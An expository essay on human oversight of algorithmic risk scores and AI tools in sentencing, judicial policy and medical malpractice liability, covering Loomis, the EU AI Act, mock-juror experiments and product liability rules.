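The best-known US ruling on a risk score in sentencing is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment tool, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

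Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process in three ways, all of which the court rejected.

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the accuracy of the score, because the company kept the weights secret | He could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records that went into it |
| A score based on groups is not an individual sentence | The score was only one consideration, and other factors supported the sentence |
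| COMPAS takes gender into account | Including gender makes the score more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on gender |

The court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating the scores as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must include warnings for the judge, including that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities.

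In its answer on accuracy, the court treated an explanation as a list of inputs. Loomis could have found a wrong entry in that list, but he could not have learned how much it raised his score. A defendant with a PSA score can work this out from the published points. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Sentencing judges must now be warned about this lack of understanding, but the warning does not help them understand COMPAS.

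The two European rulings on credit scores demanded more. People refused credit can ask how the procedure used their data, even if they cannot have the formula. European defendants are not necessarily better off than Loomis, because the GDPR largely leaves criminal justice to a separate directive. But the Court of Justice and the Wisconsin court had quite different views of what people need to know to challenge a score.

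The Wisconsin court was right to ask whether the sentencing judge had effective authority over the decision, but it accepted weak evidence, the judge's own statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. This may have been true, but people are poor judges of what influenced them. The duty to give independent reasons is not a reliable test either. The federal judges in Posner and Saran's comparison never mentioned sympathy for the defendant in their written reasons, though it had evidently affected their decisions.

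### What judges may leave to software

Judicial authorities elsewhere have since written rules for a wider range of software, including language models. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026 and covering England and Wales, promises that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides the people who choose and introduce the tools, while separate guidance makes individual judges personally responsible for material produced in their name.

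The High Court of Kerala, in India, set a stricter rule in 2025. Its policy bars district court judges from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment.

The AI Act allows judges to use such tools but regulates them more heavily the closer the tools come to the decision. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software as high-risk if it drafts a judgment or suggests how precedents apply to the facts. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges by workload is not high-risk. Neither is software that only puts the documented events of a case in order, provided that it draws no conclusions from the evidence.

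One exemption covers a design much like the reflection machine. The European Commission does not treat software as high-risk if it compares a judge's draft decision with the file and points out factual questions the judge has not addressed, as long as it does not suggest answers. The judge has already reached a view alone, so the software cannot have shaped it. A program that recommends an outcome before the judge drafts the decision would be high-risk.

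| | What judges may not hand over | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (Loomis) | Whether to imprison someone, and for how long | Provide a risk score as one consideration among others |
| England and Wales | Judicial decision-making | Support it, subject to safeguards |
| Kerala district courts | Findings, relief, orders and judgments | Tasks that the policy specifically allows |
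| EU AI Act | No outright ban in the binding articles, though the preamble states that final decisions must remain human | Draft or suggest an outcome, under the rules for high-risk systems |

All four keep the final decision with a human but differ on the steps before it, such as findings of fact. If software summarises 500 pages of evidence and leaves out the one document that matters, the judge who reads the summary still makes the decision but has much less control over it. Kerala's ban on AI findings comes closest to addressing this problem, although a summary is not formally a finding.

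Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) reports a discussion in which Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal wanted judges to do their own research first and use AI only to check it, a form of cognitive forcing that doesn't depend on software. At the same event, Justice Jill Presser described a pilot in Quebec's Superior Court that gave judges purpose-built tools and extensive training. Of the participating judges, 84% found AI compatible with their role and 89% wanted to keep using it. These figures reflect the judges' comfort with the tools but don't measure whether the tools influenced their rulings.

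### Whether people can provide the oversight that laws require

Ben Green rejects the assumption behind most of these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from various countries. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and some are meant to make human involvement meaningful, for example by requiring explanations.

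1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. Research shows that people are mostly unable to do this, even when they get explanations.
3. So the policies do not protect the public from bad algorithms.
4. They also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt such algorithms and to blame the overseer when one fails.

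Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments with clinicians give the second premise considerable support, but they don't establish it as a general rule. Some bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the tool alone, as did people who saw ChatGPT's explanations of logic questions. The judge in Wisconsin also did better under some ways of weighing the errors. The ability to oversee a tool seems to depend on the task, the time available and what information the person has that the tool lacks. It would therefore be a mistake to base a law on the assumption that people can always oversee a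 tool, or that they never can.

Other replies accept that overseers often miss errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that a human may be there for other reasons, such as to treat the person affected with dignity, to justify the decision or to slow the process down. A judge would then be assessed on more than catching the tool's mistakes. These reasons are more persuasive for courts than for hospitals, since dignified treatment does little for a patient whose cancer was missed. They also don't answer Green's fourth point, because a reassuring human presence could help a bad algorithm gain acceptance.

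An earlier paper by Laux, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes a middle course of treating overseers as fallible and supervising them too. Its measures include limited terms of office and group decisions. The AI Act's requirement that two people verify a biometric match is a small step in this direction. But two people who have seen the same recommendation may make the same mistake, so a second overseer helps most by judging the case before seeing the recommendation.

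Green's demand for evidence is the part lawmakers could adopt most easily, because they would not have to settle how good people are at oversight in general. The FDA could, for instance, ask developers who rely on the fourth criterion to show that doctors reject the software's wrong recommendations more often than its right ones. A hospital can run such a test on old cases with known diagnoses. Courts don't know how the people they detain would have behaved if released, but they can withhold a score at random and compare the decisions, as Dane County did. That trial found no significant change in either kind of error, and under Green's rule the county would have had to explain to the public why it still wanted judges to see the score.

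## Who answers when a decision made with a tool is wrong

Green's rule would apply before an agency adopts a tool, while liability law applies after someone has been harmed. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few established precedents for how AI changes malpractice cases, so the best evidence comes from legal analysis and experiments with mock jurors. Liability also matters before anyone sues, because doctors who expect blame for disagreeing with a tool have a reason to follow it.

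### When advice exposes a doctor to liability

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused them an injury. Courts decide whether the doctor breached that duty by applying the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources. Expert witnesses usually tell the jury what that standard is.

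Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied this standard to AI advice. In their example, a tool recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or unusually high, the advice may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow or reject it.

| Tool recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor probably liable |
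|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |
| High dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| High dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | No |
| High dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Yes |
| High dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |

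Without an injury there is no claim, and in the four cases with an injury, the doctor is liable only after giving the high dose, whatever the tool recommended. Doctors can therefore protect themselves by always giving standard care and using the tool only to confirm it. Price and colleagues call this the "safest" use of medical AI in a passage quoted by AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Patients who would have done better with the high dose then don't receive it.

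The standard of care can change because it depends largely on what competent doctors do. If most oncologists followed dosing software, a doctor who rejected its correct advice could be liable. HealthExec quotes a prediction by Price and colleagues that doctors will be able to cite AI advice in their defence well before courts penalise them for rejecting it. One reason to expect this order is that US courts often accept the practice of a respectable minority of doctors, so older methods remain defensible for a long time.

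### How lay people judge the four harmful cases

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented the four harmful cases to a sample of US adults. Each person read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the high dose was 4,500 mg. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The German physicians matter because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often settle malpractice cases.

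| Advice and response | Liable according to Price and colleagues | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, followed | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, followed | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In 2020, lay people rated a doctor who rejected the tool's advice to give a high dose worse than one who followed it. In the later samples, the two ratings were about equal. If people cared only about standard care, the doctor who rejected the high dose would have been rated much better, so they apparently gave doctors credit both for standard care and for following the tool. That would reduce the legal risk of following a tool's unusual advice, but it also means that a doctor who sticks to standard care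 against the tool's advice gets less protection than Price and colleagues expected.

Tacconelli and colleagues regard the later US result as a successful replication. The four cases ranked in the same order, but the effect was much smaller. Rejecting standard advice lowered the doctor's score by 1.9 points in 2020 and by 0.7 in 2023. The change may be due to people becoming less impressed by AI, or to the different samples and slightly different question.

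Tobia and colleagues also excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished the 2020 experiment, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. If the four groups started at about the same size, the group who read about a doctor rejecting the high dose lost 45% of its participants, compared with 22% for the group who read about a doctor following standard advice. The results held when the researchers included everyone.

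The patient was harmed in every version, so the tool was always right when the doctor rejected its advice and wrong when the doctor followed it. Participants therefore thought it more reasonable to follow wrong advice than to reject right advice. They never saw a doctor who had saved the patient by rejecting the tool's advice. Real jurors don't either, because that patient has no reason to sue.

### Radiologists who overrule a correct warning

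The chemotherapy experiments collected ratings, not verdicts. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 lay people to decide whether a radiologist was liable for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system. The results for the brain bleed were:

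| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but people sided with the patient most often when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that was right. In the lung cancer case, 79% did so when the AI had found the cancer. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection by itself. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance, because each version had at most about 260 people.

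The researchers did not test why a correct AI warning hurts the radiologist's defense. Jurors may treat the warning as proof that a competent person would have seen the bleed. That inference is partly reasonable, but software can also detect things that competent radiologists miss. Bernstein suspects that people think AI gets everything right. In a fifth version, participants also learned how often the AI's warnings are false, and fewer sided with the patient.

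That figure can be surprisingly high even for a good tool. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 19 of them, along with 49 of the 980 normal scans (5%). Then

false warnings / all warnings = 49 / (49 + 19) ≈ 72%

A radiologist who dismissed every warning would be right 72% of the time, but doing so would be dangerously careless because the other 28% of warnings are correct. Jurors who hear only that the AI found the bleed in question do not know how many false warnings the radiologist had to deal with.

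Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge liability. In a follow-up experiment with 282 people, the AI again flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist again dismissed it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it once before and once after, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, which is close to the figure for no AI in the first experiment. Reading the scan first is also a form of cognitive forcing, so it may reduce both over-reliance and legal risk. However, it takes extra time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

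Unlike the participants in these experiments, jurors in real trials hear competing experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can still matter.

### From blame to deference

A simple model shows how this penalty could affect a radiologist's next decision. A radiologist who thinks only of personal risk orders another scan when

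chance that the warning is right × chance of losing in court × cost of losing > cost of ordering the scan

Suppose the chance of losing a lawsuit is 56% without AI, and the radiologist orders another scan whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds 4%. If an AI warning raises the chance of losing to 73%, the threshold falls to 4% × 56/73, or about 3.1%. The radiologist's opinion of the original scan has not changed, but some patients now get an extra scan. A few of them will have a bleed, and the rest will have the worry and expense of what Bernstein calls defensive medicine.

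In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird describes the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Nobody could sue the clinicians in the experiments with planted errors, so those experiments may underestimate how often doctors follow warnings in practice, at least when following one means ordering another test.

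Physicians can also feel at risk when they follow the tool. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagines trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then dies by suicide, and concludes that it is "still the psychiatrist's fault". Others worry about disagreeing with a tool and turning out to be wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

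The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls what that psychiatrist fears a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, attention centred on the errors of operators or pilots who had struggled to understand what their automated systems were doing.

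Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people assume the human operator controls the technology. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), the law professor Brian Sheppard says software companies usually have little exposure, which leaves practitioners "holding the bag".

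The mock-juror results fit Elish's cases less well. The nearest medical equivalent of those cases is a doctor who follows bad advice without being able to check it, and lay people were fairly lenient towards doctors who followed bad advice. They were harshest on the radiologist who had overruled the AI, and so had plainly exercised control. However, participants judged only the doctor and had no chance to blame the developer or the hospital, so the results can't show whether the doctor took blame that belonged to someone else.

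Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked about both the technician and the AI. Their 166 participants imagined being patients while they watched a technician scan a leg for blood clots. When the technician made a mistake, participants rated the technician lower even if an AI caught it and the scan succeeded. Their trust in the AI barely depended on how well the technician did. But the technician was the one who made the mistake, so the study doesn't test Elish's idea. That would require an AI that makes the mistake and a human who has no realistic way to notice it.

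Contracts may create moral crumple zones more reliably than jurors do. In Alabama, Joshua Sampson's widow sued over his death after a screening programme for heart abnormalities. The trial court ruled for HeartWise, the company behind the programme, without a trial, and she appealed to the state's supreme court (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, 2023). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A clause like that gives doctors formal authority, and the liability that goes with it, whether or not they could have caught the error.

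### Explanations as evidence

None of these experiments varied whether the AI gave reasons, so nobody knows how an explanation on the record would affect a verdict. It could plausibly favor either side.

A doctor might follow an AI tool's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia even though the heat map highlights the patient's bones instead of the lungs. The patient's lawyer could show the map to jurors, who may find the warning obvious because they already know the diagnosis was wrong. Without the map, the doctor could say that nothing on the screen pointed to the error. The doctor's best defence against this evidence would be that competent doctors also miss such warnings, as clinicians seem to have done in the chest X-ray experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

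For a doctor who rejects advice, the quality of the explanation matters more. If the AI outlined the bleed and the radiologist still dismissed it, the outline makes the mistake look worse. But if the explanation was visibly poor and the radiologist noted that as the reason for rejecting the advice, the record shows that they exercised judgement. A specific note made at the time should help more than a standard phrase. The experiments on error rates suggest that telling the jury how reliable the tool is in general can also help a doctor.

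Explanations can also shift blame from the developer to the doctor. In the US, software that lets doctors review the basis of its recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device. If a recommendation is wrong, the developer could argue in court that the doctor had everything needed to catch the error. That argument is weak if the doctor had only forty seconds to read the explanation, but a jury may not hear that.

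### Hospitals and developers

Injured patients can also sue the hospital. A US hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and sometimes for the negligence of independent doctors it presents as its own staff. It can also be negligent itself, for example by appointing a surgeon without checking the surgeon's record. Patients might argue that buying software without checking its record is similarly negligent.

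Price and Cohen go further in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, proposing that hospitals be broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. Their main reason is that the same tool can perform very differently from one hospital to another, so someone has to monitor it locally. If a developer withholds the information a hospital needs to monitor the tool, liability would shift to the developer. The proposal fits the evidence on over-reliance, because hospitals, not individual radiologists, usually control the workload and decide whether the AI's result appears before or after the first reading.

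Suing a developer in the United States is harder. Makers of defective products are strictly liable, so the patient does not have to prove carelessness. A tool trained mostly on white patients and sold without a warning about this might count as defective. But the doctor's formal authority over the decision, which is supposed to protect patients, also helps protect developers from such claims. Courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, reasoning that it only gives recommendations and the doctor decides.

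A device's route through the FDA can also affect whether claims under state law can go ahead. The US Supreme Court ruled in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that the strictest form of FDA approval blocks many of these claims. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it had allowed them for a device that the FDA cleared as equivalent to an older one. Most medical AI reaches the market through this kind of clearance. The Court has not settled the question for the FDA's "De Novo" route for new kinds of device, which the Sepsis ImmunoScore took.

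The European Union is about to make claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients still have to show that a defect caused their injury, but several rules help them:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and to present it in an understandable form.
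- If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.
- The developer's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the injury.

The last rule differs most from the Alabama case. A developer could not reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error, or use a licence to exclude its liability to the patient. Developers will still win many cases, because one wrong output does not make a product defective. If a tool misses 5% of bleeds and the best alternatives miss 10%, a court may well find that the tool was as safe as people were entitled to expect. National law still governs claims that a doctor was negligent. The European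 Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants a similar shift. In November 2026 it called for laws to shield physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants claims directed at developers and vendors, and possibly at health systems that require doctors to use a tool. Its framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make customers cover a vendor's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the tools, while the device makers' trade group opposes extra monitoring that ignores a product's risk.

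The AMA's liability shield would be fair to a doctor who could not have known that a tool was using incomplete laboratory results. But its effect on how readily doctors defer to the tool would depend on its wording. If "used as intended" came to mean that the doctor followed the recommendation, following it would carry almost no legal risk, while overriding it would carry as much as before. Protecting careful, documented overrides as well would avoid giving doctors another reason to agree with the tool.

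### What judges answer for

A defendant whom a judge wrongly jails can rarely sue the judge. US judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lacked any jurisdiction. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), the Supreme Court applied this immunity to a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. The immunity is meant to let judges decide without fear that the losing side will sue them. Fear of damages therefore cannot explain why judges follow risk scores, although fear of bad publicity or of losing an election can.

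Suing a score's developer has not worked either. A New Jersey court that used the PSA released a man who was charged with killing Christian Rodgers days later. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the PSA, but in Rodgers v. Christie (2020) a federal appeals court held that the PSA was not a product under the state's liability law. The new European directive would do little for a wrongly detained defendant, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not the loss of liberty as such.

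Judges answer for their decisions by giving reasons that a higher court can review. An appeal can correct a decision, whereas a malpractice claim against a doctor can only compensate for the harm. But appeal judges see only the file and the stated reasons, not how the trial judge reached the decision.

| What influenced the judge | What an appeal court can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
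| A score with published points | The facts, the arithmetic and the local release policy | Whether the judge would have decided differently without it |
| A score with secret weights | The facts entered | How those facts produced the score, and how much the score mattered |
| A draft written by AI | The citations, facts and reasoning in the final text | Which parts the judge thought through |
| An AI summary of the evidence | Omissions, if the court has both the summary and the file | What the judge would have noticed in the full file |

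Appeal courts are good at catching errors that appear in the text of an order. In Shahid v. Esaam (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce-related order that a lawyer had drafted and the trial judge had signed, because it relied on cases that did not exist. The court suspected that AI had invented them. If the cases had been real but one-sided, the appeal judges would have had much less reason to ask who had chosen them.

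A score's influence on a judge's discretion is harder to review. US appeal courts generally decide questions of law afresh but defer to the trial judge on findings of fact and discretionary choices such as bail. They defer partly because the trial judge heard the parties and weighed the evidence. If the judge simply adopted a score, that reason no longer applies, but the appeal court cannot tell whether this happened. Requiring independent reasons, as Loomis does, doesn't solve this, because a judge can find them after deciding based on the score.

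If judges recorded their provisional view before seeing the score, like a radiologist's first reading, an appeal court could compare it with the final decision. An unchanged view would suggest that the judge had decided independently, while a change would give the defence a reason to ask what in the score had justified it. But bail hearings are so short that judges would have little time to write such a note. Appeals are also slow, and a defendant held for two weeks may be free before a higher court looks at the case.
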